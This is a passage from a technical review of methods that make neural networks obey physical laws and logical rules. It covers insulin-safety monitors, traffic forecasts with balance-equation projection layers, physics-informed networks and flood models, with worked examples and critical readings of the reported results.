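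The penalty seems to make the networks less sensitive to small disturbances. Zhou, Kouzel and Alemzadeh (2022), in *Robustness Testing of Data and Knowledge Driven Anomaly Detection in Cyber-Physical Systems*, added random noise to the sensor data, and separately made tiny changes designed to mislead the network. One of these deliberate changes turned a verdict of "unsafe" with 93% confidence into "safe" with almost 100%. Training with the penalty reduced the share of flipped verdicts by up to 22% on average under noise and up to 54% under the deliberate changes. This is probably because the rules use only a few broad features of the input, such as whether glucose is rising, which a small disturbance rarely alters.

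### KnowSafe: from alarm to correction

The 2021 paper tested a simple automatic response in which the program, after an alarm, either stopped the insulin or delivered a fixed maximum dose. This prevented 54% of the hazards and caused eight new ones when the alarms came from the fitted rules, compared with 39% prevented and 177 caused when they came from a plain network. *KnowSafe* (Zhou, Kouzel and colleagues, 2023) replaced the fixed response with a plan that the system computes in three steps.

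1. A network forecasts glucose and insulin on board, once for the next 30 minutes and once for the next two hours. If either forecast leaves the safe region, the system predicts a hazard.
2. A search algorithm looks for a path back to the target range that arrives before the predicted hazard. Along the path, glucose may fall by at most 5 mg/dL and rise by at most 3 mg/dL every five minutes.
3. A second network converts the path into insulin commands.

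Training penalizes both networks for breaking rules. The first network is penalized when its forecast changes by more than a set limit from one step to the next. As in STLnet, this penalty depends on the distance to the nearest permitted value. The second network is penalized when its command contradicts a list of STL correction rules. One of these requires more insulin if glucose is above the target and rising while insulin on board is low and falling. Zhou and colleagues call these rules soft constraints.

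In reruns of 6,545 hazardous simulations, KnowSafe prevented the hazard in 92.8%. Glucose still rose above 180 in 6.5% of these runs and fell below 70 in 0.7%, but never below 54, the threshold for more severe low glucose. In 11,095 runs without a hazard, KnowSafe intervened unnecessarily in 5.4% and caused no new hazards.

A version of KnowSafe with the same architecture but no rules prevented 52.7% of the hazards, and rules without networks prevented 50.9%. This is good evidence that combining them helps, but the experiment removed the rules from all three steps at once, so it can't show at which step they mattered most. A version that kept the rules but skipped the path search prevented 88.5%. The abstract compares KnowSafe with "data-driven" methods at 52.7%, but another purely data-driven network in the same table prevented 85.4%. Its main weakness was that it also intervened in 97%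 of the harmless runs and created new hazards in 21% of them.

A plausible limit on glucose changes can fail outside the simulator. In Kushner and colleagues' trial records, glucose fell from 81 to 43 mg/dL in half an hour, an average of more than 6 mg/dL every five minutes. A limit of 5 mg/dL every five minutes is reasonable for a planned recovery, but if a designer gave the forecasting network the same limit, training would penalise it for correctly predicting this fall, the kind of event the monitor is meant to catch. The simulated nights had no meals during the run, so they hardly tested the limit on rises either.

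### Tests with real data and real people

The journal version includes one test on clinical records, from 168 people who had used a commercial automated pump for six months. The fitted rules reached an F1 score of 0.86 and the networks with the penalty 0.85, well below the fitted rules' scores in simulation. The monitors predicted 99.5% of the recorded episodes of very low or very high glucose. The test replayed existing records, so it cannot show whether the warnings would have changed anyone's treatment.

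Zhou and colleagues used real records to test only KnowSafe's glucose forecasts, which had errors of 6.3 and 7.7 mg/dL on two datasets. The records contain too few hazards to test the rest of the system, and the researchers considered a live trial too dangerous for patients. They also ran the software on a Raspberry Pi 4, a small computer, where a correction took about 25 milliseconds of each five-minute cycle. The final version of *KnowSafe* appeared in late 2025 and still included no test on a person.

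Follow-up work, also in simulation, has moved towards checking each dose before delivery. *Integrating Neural Differential Forecasting with Safe Reinforcement Learning for Blood Glucose Regulation* (Liu, Zhang and Zhou, 2025) uses a network to forecast glucose for 30 minutes after a proposed dose, with a safety margin based on past forecast errors. If the forecast falls too low or too fast, the program searches for the largest reduced dose that passes. When glucose is high and rising, it skips this check and relies on fixed limits. The abstract reports 87.9% of time in the target range, which matches the average of the three patients listed individually, but the average for the whole group is 83.75%.

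In that group, glucose was below 70 for 8.8% of the time, less than half the figure for two standard controllers but more than twice the usual clinical limit of 4%. The earlier monitors' rules could not express such a limit, because it concerns total time rather than a single moment. *Cumulative-Time Signal Temporal Logic* (2025) adds an operator that lets a monitor check whether glucose stays below 70 for less than 4% of a window, even if the low readings are scattered. On 100 simulated traces, the monitor could often determine early whether a rule was met, which cut simulation time by 17.5%. *SENTIL* (2026) estimates how likely a simulated patient is to obey a rule, using 1,000 variations of a day with three meals.

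Rules can also place hard constraints on the controller's commands, unlike the training penalty. *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes a simple shield that blocks every insulin bolus when glucose is below 70 and makes the simulated patient eat.

*GlucOS* (Venugopalan, Vijayanand and colleagues, 2024) describes an insulin system with a hard safety limit, which seven people used in daily life. A neural network proposes doses, and the system compares them with those of a simple controller that reacts only to measured glucose and past insulin. The network can give at most three hours' worth of background insulin more than the simple controller would, which is three units for someone who needs one unit an hour. This limit holds even if an attacker has replaced the network, but Venugopalan and colleagues accept that a wrong prediction within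 the limit can still cause low glucose.

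## Traffic forecasts that balance at every junction

A conservation law is harder to enforce than a limit on one insulin dose, where a program can simply cut off the excess. The law ties several outputs together, so changing one output to satisfy one equation can break another. *Understanding Data Influence in Transportation Networks* (Attari, Fan and Royset, 2026) addresses this problem in traffic forecasts for the freeways around Sacramento, California. The number of vehicles passing one detector should match the number passing the next, after accounting for those that join or leave in between. A neural network forecasts the flows, and a final layer adjusts them so that they satisfy a set of balance equations. The layer stays in place during training and use, so the balance is a hard constraint. It uses the HardNet-Aff formula from *HardNet* (Min and Azizan, 2024).

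### Balance equations for Sacramento

The data are hourly readings from 318 freeway links between January and May 2025. For each link, the network receives the flow, speed and occupancy of the past 24 hours and forecasts the flow in the next hour. Two graph layers combine each link's data with those of its neighbours, and an LSTM then models the changes over time. Attari and colleagues trained on the first 70% of the period and tested on the last 15%.

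The road map gave 312 candidate balance equations. Attari and colleagues kept the 62 that the measured flows roughly obeyed, with an imbalance of at most 10% of the flow involved on average and at most 30% in 95% of the hours. Each equation links two successive stations, so none covers a place where a road splits, and most of the network has no balance rule. The equations require the difference between the two flows to match its average over the training period rather than be zero, which allows for traffic on unmonitored ramps. The method also accepts capacity limits, but the experiments imposed only the balance equations.

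| Vehicles per hour | Without the layer | With the layer |
|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute error | 267.2 | 263.7 |
| Root-mean-square error | 443.8 | 439.8 |
| Average imbalance | 122 | 0.0001 |
| Largest imbalance | 536 | 0.0006 |

The layer removed the imbalance except for rounding errors. Attari and colleagues describe the gain in accuracy as small, and it may be due to chance. In a later test, they report percentage changes relative to the same two networks. These imply mean errors of about 252 without the layer and 270 with it, which would make the network with the layer less accurate. They did not test a network with a penalty or report running times.

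### How the correction works

HardNet-Aff handles linear rules, in which a weighted sum of the outputs must stay between a lower and an upper limit. An equation is a rule whose two limits are equal. The weights form a matrix A with one row per rule and one column per output. For a raw forecast f, the layer works in three steps:

1. It calculates A f, the value of each weighted sum.
2. It calculates r, the change that each sum needs. A sum below its lower limit has to rise to that limit, a sum above its upper limit has to fall to it, and the change for every other sum is zero.
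3. It finds the smallest change d to the forecast that produces exactly these changes, so that A d = r.

The smallest d is a combination of the rows of A, which means that d = Aᵀw for some list of weights w. Substituting this into A d = r gives A Aᵀw = r. Solving for w leads to the formula

corrected forecast = f + Aᵀ(A Aᵀ)⁻¹ r

Multiplying the corrected forecast by A gives A f + r, so every sum ends up within its limits.

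The formula works only if at least one forecast satisfies all the rules. It also requires that no row of A be a linear combination of the others, because A Aᵀ would then have no inverse. A therefore cannot have more rows than the network has outputs, although each row can carry both a lower and an upper limit. Min and Azizan prove that if the true function obeys the rules and plain networks can approximate it as closely as desired, networks with the layer can too.

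Suppose 100 vehicles enter a junction with two exits, and the first exit can take at most 60. The rows of A are (1, 1) for the balance and (1, 0) for the capacity. Under the formula, the forecast for the first exit changes by the capacity entry of r, and the forecast for the second changes by the balance entry minus the capacity entry.

| Raw forecast | Sum of exits (must be 100) | First exit (at most 60) | r | Corrected forecast |
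|---|---|---|---|---|
| (70, 40) | 110 | 70 | (−10, −10) | (60, 40) |
| (58, 50) | 108 | 58 | (−8, 0) | (58, 42) |

### Why the result may not be the nearest forecast

For (70, 40), the corrected forecast is also the nearest permitted one. For (58, 50), the formula gives (58, 42), which is 8 away from the raw forecast, even though a nearer permitted forecast exists. Taking four vehicles from each exit gives (54, 46), which obeys both rules and is 5.7 away. The formula doesn't produce this forecast because step 3 leaves the value of every satisfied rule unchanged. The first exit's flow of 58 satisfies the capacity rule, so it stays at 58 and the formula subtracts all eight vehicles from the second exit.

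Min and Azizan call this a parallel projection, because the forecast moves parallel to the boundaries of the rules it already satisfies. It is not a projection in the usual sense, so a capacity limit can change the result even when the forecast is below it. Without the limit on the first exit, the formula gives (54, 46). Replacing that limit with a limit of 60 on the second exit gives (50, 50).

The correction can also make a forecast worse even when all the rules are right. Moving a forecast to the nearest permitted point never takes it further from a true value that obeys linear rules, but the formula can move it to a different point. If the true flows are (50, 50), the raw forecast of (58, 50) is off by 8 and the nearest permitted forecast by 5.7, but the formula's result is off by 11.3. Training with the layer in place can partly compensate, because the network learns to produce raw forecasts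 that are accurate once corrected.

When all the rules are equations, the formula gives the nearest permitted forecast, because every rule must hold exactly. The Sacramento layer is therefore a true projection. If two stations share no equation with other stations, the layer splits the excess equally between them.

### Capacity limits on every road

If the second exit also gets a limit, say 70, the matrix has three rows for two outputs and A Aᵀ has no inverse. A generalised inverse exists for every matrix, but using it here turns (58, 50) into about (55.3, 47.3), which is still 2.7 vehicles too many. In Sacramento, capacity limits on all 318 links plus the 62 balance equations would make 380 rows for 318 outputs, so HardNet-Aff could not enforce them all.

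*CAffNet* (Zhao, Lee and colleagues, 2026) removes this restriction. Its layer goes through combinations of rules and calculates a point where each combination holds exactly. It discards the points that break any other rule and chooses the remaining point closest to the raw forecast. A second network can shift these points along the boundary of the permitted region if that improves the result. With limits on both exits and no shift, the layer changes (58, 50) to (54, 46).

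The number of combinations can grow exponentially with the number of rules. In a test with five outputs, five inequalities and three equations, HardNet-Aff broke the equations in almost every case and CAffNet never did. But CAffNet took 1.3 seconds for 1,000 cases, while HardNet-Aff took 1.8 milliseconds and a network trained with a penalty took 1.2 milliseconds. A version of CAffNet that tries fewer combinations took 0.7 seconds. A conventional optimiser needed 26 seconds, so CAffNet can still be useful for small problems. With hundreds of capacity limits, there would be too many combinations to try.

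Zhao and colleagues also tried adding the layer only after training, but their simulated robot then got stuck near an obstacle and never reached its goal. *Enforcing Hard Linear Constraints in Deep Learning Models with Decision Rules* avoids both the combinations and any optimisation at run time. It trains one network for accuracy and a second that always obeys the rules, then mixes their outputs so that the result obeys them too.

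### Physics-informed neural networks

Many physical laws, such as the water tank's mass balance, concern rates of change. A physics-informed neural network (PINN), which Maziar Raissi and colleagues introduced in 2019, learns such a law through a penalty. The network takes a time, and usually a position, and returns the physical quantity at that point, such as the water level. The training program calculates the exact derivatives of this output and inserts them into the law at many sample points, including points without measurements. It then adds the squared violation to the ordinary error. The law can therefore fill gaps between sparse measurements, but it remains a soft constraint.

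Weighting the penalty more heavily can improve conservation but make the solution less accurate. Baez, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Guaranteeing Conservation of Integrals with Projection in Physics-Informed Neural Networks*, added a further penalty for changes in a total that should be conserved, such as a fluid's momentum. Raising its weight from 0 to 100 cut the average error in the conserved totals from 2.3 to 0.22 but increased the error in the solution from 4.3% to 6.7%.

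When a total is conserved, a short formula can replace the penalty. The program adds up the network's outputs over a grid and spreads any difference from the known total equally across the grid points. If four points hold 3, 5, 4 and 4 units and the total should be 20, each point gains one unit. To conserve a sum of squares, such as energy, the program multiplies all the values by the same factor. The printed formula for this factor leaves out the grid spacing. Both corrections give the nearest permitted values, but they require the correct total at every moment, which Baez and colleagues calculated from a reference solution. A correct total also does not ensure correct individual values. If all four missing units belong at the first point, the correction still adds only one there.

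Baez and colleagues write that the projection gave the most accurate solution in 11 of 15 comparisons, but their tables show that it did so in nine. The clearest exception is a two-dimensional flow problem, where the plain PINN's error was 1.6% and the projected versions' errors were between 8% and 24%. The 1.6% may be a misprint, since they also write that the methods never differed by a factor of ten.

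### Nonlinear laws and rates of change

A rule that multiplies outputs together is nonlinear. On a road, for example, flow equals density times speed. A forecast of 30 vehicles per kilometre, 60 km/h and 2,000 vehicles an hour breaks this law by 200 vehicles an hour, since 30 × 60 is 1,800. *HardNet++* (Goertzen, Alim and colleagues, 2026) handles such laws by correcting the forecast repeatedly. At each step, the layer replaces the law with a linear approximation around the current forecast and makes a HardNet correction. It adds a small number to the diagonal of A Aᵀ, which limits the step size, guarantees that the matrix has an inverse, and lets the forecast move away from the boundaries of satisfied rules when necessary.

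In the example, the first step reduces the error from 200 to about 3.5, and the second reduces it to about 0.001. The correction mostly changes density and speed, and hardly changes flow, because of the units. Changing the speed by one km/h alters the balance far more than changing the flow by one vehicle an hour.

Goertzen and colleagues prove that the violation shrinks exponentially if the rules are smooth enough, the broken rules do not become degenerate, and the added number is large enough. A finite number of steps still leaves a small violation. They tested the method on path planning for a simulated vehicle, with 50 variables and 80 constraints. After 500 steps, the largest error in the equations of motion was 0.058, compared with 0.209 for a network trained with a penalty. DC3 is an older method that solves the equations first and then reduces the other violations. It satisfied the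 equations of motion exactly, but the objective value of its plans was on average 14% above the optimum.

Rates of change are harder to correct because they depend on the network's whole output curve. If a layer changes a tank's level at one moment, the rate at that moment depends on what the layer does to the levels just before and after. *DAE-HardNet* (Golder, Roy and Hasan, 2025) treats the rates as additional outputs. Its layer adjusts the values and rates together until they satisfy the physical law, and a Taylor approximation keeps the rates roughly consistent with the network's output at a nearby point. An extra term in the training loss pulls the slopes of the output curve towards the adjusted rates.

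Golder and colleagues calculate their method's violations from the adjusted rates, which satisfy the law almost perfectly by construction, so a small reported violation doesn't show that the actual slopes do. In one test with only 100 data points, the reported violation was below 0.000001, but the mean squared difference between the adjusted rates and the actual slopes was 6.1. They calculated the PINN's violation from the actual slopes, so the comparison favours their own method.

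The table compares each method with a network that has only a penalty. Violations and errors are comparable only within a row.

| Method and test | Average violation | Error | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| HardNet-Aff, optimisation with 100 variables | 0.1 → 0 | 1.15 → 0.18 above the optimiser's cost | training: 78 → 1,344 s; use: 0.4 → 6.7 ms |
| Projection of a conserved total, wave equation | 0.40 → 0.00001 | 1.97% → 1.95% | training: 20.5 → 20.3 s |
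| HardNet++, path planning (equations of motion) | 0.0085 → 0.0013 | 25% → 1.4% above the lowest cost | not reported |
| DAE-HardNet, predators and prey | 0.058 → 0.0000002 (adjusted rates) | 0.011 → 0.009 (mean squared) | slower in training and use |

Training with the projection of a conserved total takes no longer than training with the penalty, because both methods evaluate the network on the whole grid. A PINN with neither needed only 2.3 seconds on the wave equation. DAE-HardNet's slowest part is its projection layer. Golder and colleagues suggest leaving the layer out after training, when it changes the outputs only slightly, but the outputs are then no longer guaranteed to satisfy the constraints. The same is true when STLnet's student runs without its teacher. The projection layer also does not always improve accuracy. In Golder and colleagues' test on a chemical reaction, DAE-HardNet's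 mean squared error was about five times the PINN's.

A hard constraint can be most useful outside the range of the training data. *Stable and Interpretable Multi-Mode Rheological Universal Differential Equations* (Das, King and colleagues, 2026) models the flow of polymers with a neural network inside a differential equation. A projection layer enforces a thermodynamic inequality at every time step, and other measures help stabilise training. The resulting models stayed stable in types of flow missing from the training data, where unconstrained models can diverge.

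### When the law is wrong

These guarantees apply to the equations in the program. Zhao and colleagues warn that a guarantee does not make the constraints complete or the model of the system accurate. In Sacramento, 250 of the 312 candidate equations failed the test against measured traffic, and the other 62 are only approximate. For two stations with 2,000 vehicles an hour each, an equation could pass the test with an average imbalance as large as 400 vehicles, so an imbalance of 122 in a raw forecast is not necessarily a mistake.

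Attari and colleagues found that the layer removes 7.7% of the squared training gradient on average and 10.9% at night. They attribute the higher share at night to low and variable traffic. If the loss is the squared error, these percentages are the share of the error that arises because the measured flows break the equations, since the corrected forecasts always satisfy them.

The fixed differences between stations may also contribute. Suppose one station averages 100 more vehicles an hour than the next over the whole day. If the raw forecast for 3 a.m. is (40, 35), the layer changes it to (87.5, −12.5) to keep that difference, which gives the second station a negative number of vehicles. A capacity rule with a lower limit of zero would prevent this, but the experiments did not include one.

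Event detection faces a more serious problem when traffic stops moving. If three successive stations should have equal flows and the raw forecast is (1,000, 1,000, 700), the projection changes it to (900, 900, 900). Whether this helps depends on why the last number was low.

- A faulty detector. If 1,000 vehicles will pass every station and a bad reading caused the low forecast, the overall distance from the truth falls from 300 to 173. But the error has spread, because two forecasts that were exactly right are now 100 vehicles too low.
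- A crash between the second and third stations. If 300 vehicles get stuck in a queue, the raw forecast is exactly right. The correction makes all three numbers wrong and removes the drop that would have revealed the crash.

The corrected forecasts can never contain an event defined as "at least 200 fewer vehicles at the third station than at the second". The formula stating that this event does not occur has a robustness of 200 in every hour, whatever happens on the road. A network trained with a penalty instead of the correction could still learn to forecast such drops if the training data contained enough of them.

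The imbalance in the raw forecast does not reliably indicate an event either. Training removes the part of the gradient that would correct this imbalance, so the network does not learn to make it realistic. An event detector needs the measured flows, or forecasts from a separate network trained without the layer.

A faulty sensor can also corrupt the rule. Suppose the entry detector at the junction with two exits counts only 80 of the 100 vehicles, and the raw forecast of (55, 45) is correct. HardNet-Aff changes the forecast to (55, 25), and a projection to the nearest permitted point would give (45, 35). Both results add up to the faulty count of 80, so checking the balance would not reveal the error.

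Attari and colleagues tested the effect of missing training data, but not of faulty readings during use. They hid the readings of the ten stations with the greatest influence on the forecasts, retrained both networks, and tested them with all the data restored. The mean error rose to 384 vehicles an hour without the layer and 390 with it. Hiding the ten least influential stations left the errors at 264 and 265. The balance equations therefore did not make up for the missing information.

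Attari and colleagues propose, as future work, equations that change in response to incidents. A simpler remedy is to allow some imbalance, which HardNet-Aff can do because each rule has a lower and an upper limit. With a tolerance of 100 vehicles between successive stations, (1,000, 1,000, 700) becomes about (933, 933, 833), so part of the drop remains visible. The physically complete equation would include the queue, whose growth equals vehicles in minus vehicles out. But if the network can output any value for that growth, any forecast satisfies the equation. The equation restricts the flows only if the designer also has a measurement of the queue or a limit on it, such as the number of vehicles that fit on the road.

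## Flood and climate models with physics in their internal representation

The Sacramento layer corrects flows after a network has forecast them. Physics can also shape the quantities a network works with before it produces a forecast. The phrase "physics-aware embedding" has no fixed definition and can refer to three different designs:

- Physical quantities as inputs. A flood network can receive rainfall and terrain height along with water depth. This gives it useful information but guarantees nothing about its output.
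- Symmetries in the layers. If someone shifts or turns the input, the output shifts or turns with it. What this guarantees depends on what the network represents.
- Outputs computed from a potential. The network produces an auxiliary function, and a fixed formula turns it into physical quantities that obey a law whatever the function is. This is a hard constraint.

In *Physically consistent and uncertainty-aware learning of spatiotemporal dynamics*, Xu, Bamber and colleagues (2025) present PCNO, a model that uses physical inputs and symmetric layers and corrects its output to conserve mass. They tested it on floods and a simplified atmosphere.

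### A flow that balances whatever the network outputs

The divergence of a flow is the rate at which it spreads out from a point. In a fluid of constant density with no sources, it must be zero everywhere. *Evolutional Deep Neural Network* (2021) gives the standard way to build this into a two-dimensional model. The network outputs a single number ψ at each point, the stream function, and the program computes the velocities from its slopes:

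u = ∂ψ/∂y (eastward), v = −∂ψ/∂x (northward)

The divergence is ∂u/∂x + ∂v/∂y = ∂²ψ/∂x∂y − ∂²ψ/∂y∂x. The order of differentiation does not matter for a smooth function, so the two terms cancel.

The same cancellation occurs on a grid. Suppose an untrained network outputs ψ = 2 at the south-west corner of a square cell, 5 at the south-east, 9 at the north-east and 4 at the north-west. The flow through each edge is the difference between the values at its ends.

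| Edge | Difference | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| West | 4 − 2 = 2 | in |
| North | 9 − 4 = 5 | in |
| East | 9 − 5 = 4 | out |
| South | 5 − 2 = 3 | out |

Inflow and outflow are both 7 units. If the network outputs 100 instead of 9 at the north-east corner, both rise to 98, so the flow is absurd but still balances. *Deep Fluids* (2018) used this construction in an early network for fluid simulation.

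The formula excludes every flow with a source or sink, such as rain landing on a field or water going down a drain. It also excludes some flows with zero divergence. Water spreading from a well has zero divergence everywhere outside the well, but no single stream function describes the flow all the way around it. On a periodic map, where the right edge joins the left and the top joins the bottom, a periodic stream function always gives an average velocity of zero, so it cannot represent a steady uniform current. Richter-Powell, Lipman and Chen (2022) prove in *Neural Conservation Laws* that a constant flow is the only thing their more general construction can miss on such a map, and they add it back separately.

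### Time as another direction

In a flood, the depth changes, so the horizontal flow does not have zero divergence. Without rain or infiltration, the law is instead

∂(depth)/∂t + ∂(eastward flow)/∂x + ∂(northward flow)/∂y = 0

where "flow" means depth times velocity. Richter-Powell and colleagues treat time as one more direction. The law then states that a field with three components (depth and the two flows) has zero divergence in space and time, and a potential can again guarantee it.

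They compared this with a network that guaranteed only a divergence-free velocity and used a separate network for density. Both reached very small training losses on a simulated fluid of varying density, but only the model with the complete law moved the density correctly. The program must divide the flow by the density to recover the velocity. This division fails where the density is zero, and in a flood model the corresponding quantity, depth, is zero on all dry land.

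The guarantee also does not prevent wrong depth forecasts, because the network produces the flow as well as the depth. In one dimension, depth = ∂a/∂x and flow = −∂a/∂t for some potential a. Any smooth depth forecast fits this form, since integrating it over x gives a suitable a. The formula then gives the flow needed to balance the changes in depth. In the water tank example, a network could forecast the wrong level of 3.5 m together with an outflow of 8 cubic metres, and the two would be consistent. The error would show up only when the forecast was compared with the flow meter, which recorded 4 cubic metres.

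Prakash and Klasky (2026) acknowledge in *Structure-preserving variational neural fields* that the quantity and flow in their model obey the conservation law exactly, but that whether this flow matches the physical one depends on the training data. They trained the model on a quantity carried along at constant speeds from 0.8 to 1.2 and tested it on speeds from 0.4 to 1.6. Far outside the training range, the forecasts still obeyed the conservation law but did not match the true solution at all.

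PCNO enforces the same zero-divergence condition by correcting the output. It builds on a Fourier neural operator (FNO), a network that describes a map as a sum of waves and learns how to change each one. A wave has zero divergence when its velocity is at right angles to the direction in which the wave varies. Suppose a wave varies in the direction k = (1, 2) and the network gives it the velocity (3, 1). The program calculates 1 × 3 + 2 × 1 = 5, divides by the squared length of k, also 5, to get 1, and subtracts 1 × k from the velocity. The result is (2, −1), which is at right angles to k because 1 × 2 − 2 × 1 = 0. This correction is a true projection because it removes only the part of the velocity that violates the condition.

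Xu and colleagues compared PCNO's mass layer with ClawFNO, a potential-based network, on simulated turbulence. The mass layer alone gave more accurate forecasts, especially with only 100 training examples. It also contains extra trainable weights, so the comparison does not show that projection is better than a potential in general.

### From symmetry to momentum

For momentum, Xu and colleagues rely on Noether's theorem, which links symmetries to conserved quantities. A system's linear momentum is conserved if its physics does not depend on where it is, and its angular momentum is conserved if its physics does not depend on which way it faces. For example, when two skaters push off each other on flat ice, their momenta stay equal and opposite because it makes no difference where on the ice they stand. On a slope, height matters, so both gain momentum downhill.

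Noether's theorem applies to systems that have a Lagrangian, a single function (typically kinetic minus potential energy) from which the equations of motion follow. *Exact conservation laws for neural network integrators of dynamical systems* (2022) meets this condition by representing the Lagrangian with a neural network. One layer makes the Lagrangian unchanged by shifts or rotations, so the corresponding quantities are conserved exactly.

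PCNO forecasts the next state directly, and shifting the input to its final layer shifts the output. This symmetry does not guarantee conservation. For example, a network that halves every velocity at each step treats all places and directions alike, but it slows two equal masses from 2 and 4 m/s to 1 and 2 m/s, halving their total momentum. The proof in the supplement assumes a conservative Lagrangian system, which nothing in PCNO ensures. The supplement's derivation for shifts also correctly shows that the output moves with the input, but then mistakenly drops the shift and concludes that the output stays the same.

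Rotations raise a further difficulty because Noether's theorem gives conservation laws only for continuous symmetries, not for discrete ones such as quarter turns of a grid (*Generalizing Convolutional Neural Networks for Equivariance to Lie Groups*, 2020). PCNO takes its rotation-symmetric convolutions from earlier work that the same paper lists among the discrete approaches.

In the turbulence test, PCNO's momentum error was nevertheless close to zero. That score compares only the total predicted momentum with the true total, so errors in opposite directions cancel. Simulated flows of this kind also normally have zero total momentum throughout, which makes the test easier to pass. But removing the momentum layer made the forecasts less accurate, so the symmetry is useful even if the theorem does not explain why.

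### Four floods and a simplified atmosphere

The flood tests used only the momentum layer. The equations behind the data include rain, infiltration, terrain slope and friction, all of which change the water's mass or momentum, so neither is conserved. PCNO also forecasts only depth, not the flows needed for a mass balance. It could therefore still predict water that has no source.

A symmetric layer can still make sense here because moving the water, terrain and rain together would move the flood with them. But the network also receives each cell's coordinates, so it can learn to treat places differently.

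Xu and colleagues trained their networks on ten days of the 2022 Pakistan flood, with map cells 480 m wide, and tested them on the last two days and on a 2019 flood in Mozambique. For finer maps, they trained on eight days of a 2022 flood in Australia and tested on its last day and on a 2015 flood in the UK. The depths used as ground truth came from a conventional simulator. The networks' inputs also included satellite measurements of rainfall for the whole forecast period, which would not be available in a real forecast.

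All the models, including the plain FNO, had relative errors below 10%. PCNO was more accurate than the FNO, and leaving out rainfall and terrain made both worse. Xu and colleagues show the size of these differences only in charts. The test sets are small, with room for one 48-hour forecast in the last two days of the Pakistan data and two in the Mozambique data.

The clearest benefit is speed. DiffPCNO in the table is a version that also estimates uncertainty.

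| Task | Simulator | FNO | PCNO | DiffPCNO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pakistan, two-day forecast | 24 h | 26 s | 42 s | 25 min |
| Australia, one-day forecast (30 m cells) | 4.8 h | 21 s | 21 s | 17 min |
| Training, Pakistan | – | 75 h | 70 h | 370 h |
| Training, Australia | – | 50 h | 46 h | 296 h |

The plain FNO is as fast as PCNO or faster, so the speed comes from using a network and not from the physics.

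The water depths DiffPCNO predicted were mostly within 0.2 m of the simulator's, but often differed by more than 0.9 m from depths estimated from satellite radar. Xu and colleagues attribute the larger differences to errors in the radar estimates, which depend on imprecise terrain maps. In Mozambique and the UK, DiffPCNO's map of water at least 0.5 m deep matched the observed flood better than the simulator's did. This may be partly luck, since DiffPCNO predicted deeper water throughout, probably because it was trained on floods in which the water kept rising.

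The atmospheric test was much simpler than a climate forecast. It used 1,200 simulations of waves in a single layer of air around the Earth, on a grid with cells about 200 km wide at the equator, and the models forecast 3.5 hours ahead. One version of PCNO forecast the whole period at once, so it could treat time as a dimension and apply the mass layer. It had the lowest error of the models tested and almost no divergence. Another version forecast one 15-minute step at a time and could use only the momentum layer. It was also more accurate than the models it was compared with, although turning a map of a rotating planet with mountains changes the physics.

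### Uncertainty that can break the law

DiffPCNO adds a generative network trained to model PCNO's errors. At each step, it draws a random correction, adds it to PCNO's forecast and feeds the result into the next step. Xu and colleagues repeat this 50 times and use the spread of the results as the uncertainty. The spread grew over time and was largest where the errors were largest. They do not report how often the true value fell within the predicted range, so someone issuing flood warnings could not tell whether the range is too narrow.

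The random correction comes after the mass layer, so it can break the balance again. In the turbulence test, DiffPCNO's divergence was slightly higher than PCNO's. Applying the mass layer once more at the end would restore the balance.

Prakash and Klasky avoid the problem by putting the randomness before the formula that guarantees conservation, so every sampled forecast satisfies the conservation law. They prove that the average of the samples does too, but the average can still break the relation between quantity and flow. For example, suppose the flow is the square of the quantity. Two samples with quantities of 1 and 3 then have flows of 1 and 9. Their average quantity is 2, which should give a flow of 4, but their average flow is 5.

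### Rules turned into vectors

A network can also embed the rules themselves. In *Distilling Formal Logic into Neural Spaces*, Candussio, Sarti and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer to turn STL formulas into vectors, so that formulas with similar meanings get similar vectors. They measured similarity in meaning with an older method, which calculates each formula's robustness on many random signals and compares the results. The transformer learned to reproduce these comparisons from the formulas' text alone, using a dataset of 3.3 million formulas.

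It distinguishes meaning from wording fairly well. The average similarity was 0.97 for logically equivalent formulas and 0.31 for formulas that looked alike but meant different things. Candussio and colleagues then trained a small network to predict two properties of a formula from its vector, both measured over 1,000 random signals.

| Property | Transformer: correlation | Mean error | Older method: correlation | Mean error |
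|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average robustness | 0.910 | 0.399 | 0.999 | 0.064 |
| Share of signals that obey the rule | 0.947 | 0.062 | 0.994 | 0.023 |

The transformer is less accurate, but its running time does not depend on the number of signals. It embedded 2,000 formulas in 2.2 seconds, while the older method took 2.2 seconds with 500 signals and 49 seconds with 16,000.

Two rules with similar vectors can still disagree on a particular trace. On every trace, "always below 5 m" and "always below 5.05 m" differ in robustness by only 0.05, so a good embedding should place them close together, yet a tank that peaks at 5.02 m breaks the first rule and obeys the second. The predicted share of signals that obey a rule cannot show whether the tank obeys it, because that share describes a population of random signals. Its mean error of 0.062 is also too large to reliably separate a rule that always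 holds from one that fails on one signal in twenty. The vectors are useful for searching a large collection of rules, but a program should then evaluate the chosen formula exactly, which takes little computation for a single trace.

*Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (2026) embeds the observations instead. An encoder turns camera images into vectors, and the rule limits the distance between the current image's vector and the vectors of target images, such as images of a place to avoid. The check is exact for the vectors, but it keeps a robot away from the real place only if distances between vectors reflect distances in the room.

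### From a lawful forecast to an event label

An event classifier can output physically impossible labels even when its input representation obeys physical laws. Suppose two connected basins hold 100 units of water in total, and a model forecasts 55 units in one and 45 in the other, which conserves the total. A written rule that reports an event when a basin holds more than 60 units can never report both basins at once, because that would require more than 120 units. But a trained classifier that labels each basin separately will report both if it has wrongly learned a threshold of 44 units instead of 60. To prevent this, the designer has to constrain the labels as well as the representation.

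Direct tests of physics-aware embeddings on sensor events seem to be rare. Xu and colleagues come closest by identifying which map cells lie under at least 0.5 m of water, a measure on which PCNO scored better than the plain FNO. This event is a fixed threshold at one moment, though, with no learned classifier and no pattern over time. Han and colleagues test detectors of complex events on embedded sensor data, but those embeddings contain no physical laws.

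*Neural Counterfactual Reasoning for Interacting Systems*, a research plan by Wei and Fink, covers both physical laws and logical rules. Their finished model of colliding objects passes information between surfaces and whole objects in a way that follows Newton's laws. It could forecast up to 50% further ahead than earlier models before reaching a similar error. A separate project, which had not started as of August 2025, will extract patterns such as "time above threshold" from wind-farm and hydropower data and combine them into logical rules that explain faults. The plan does not connect this project to the physical model.

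## Trajectory forecasts with no probability outside the permitted region

Most of the corrections described so far return a single forecast. A car approaching a pedestrian needs a probability distribution, because the person may go left or right around an obstacle and the car has to allow for both. A hard constraint then requires every forbidden outcome to have a probability of exactly zero.

### Cutting off a tail

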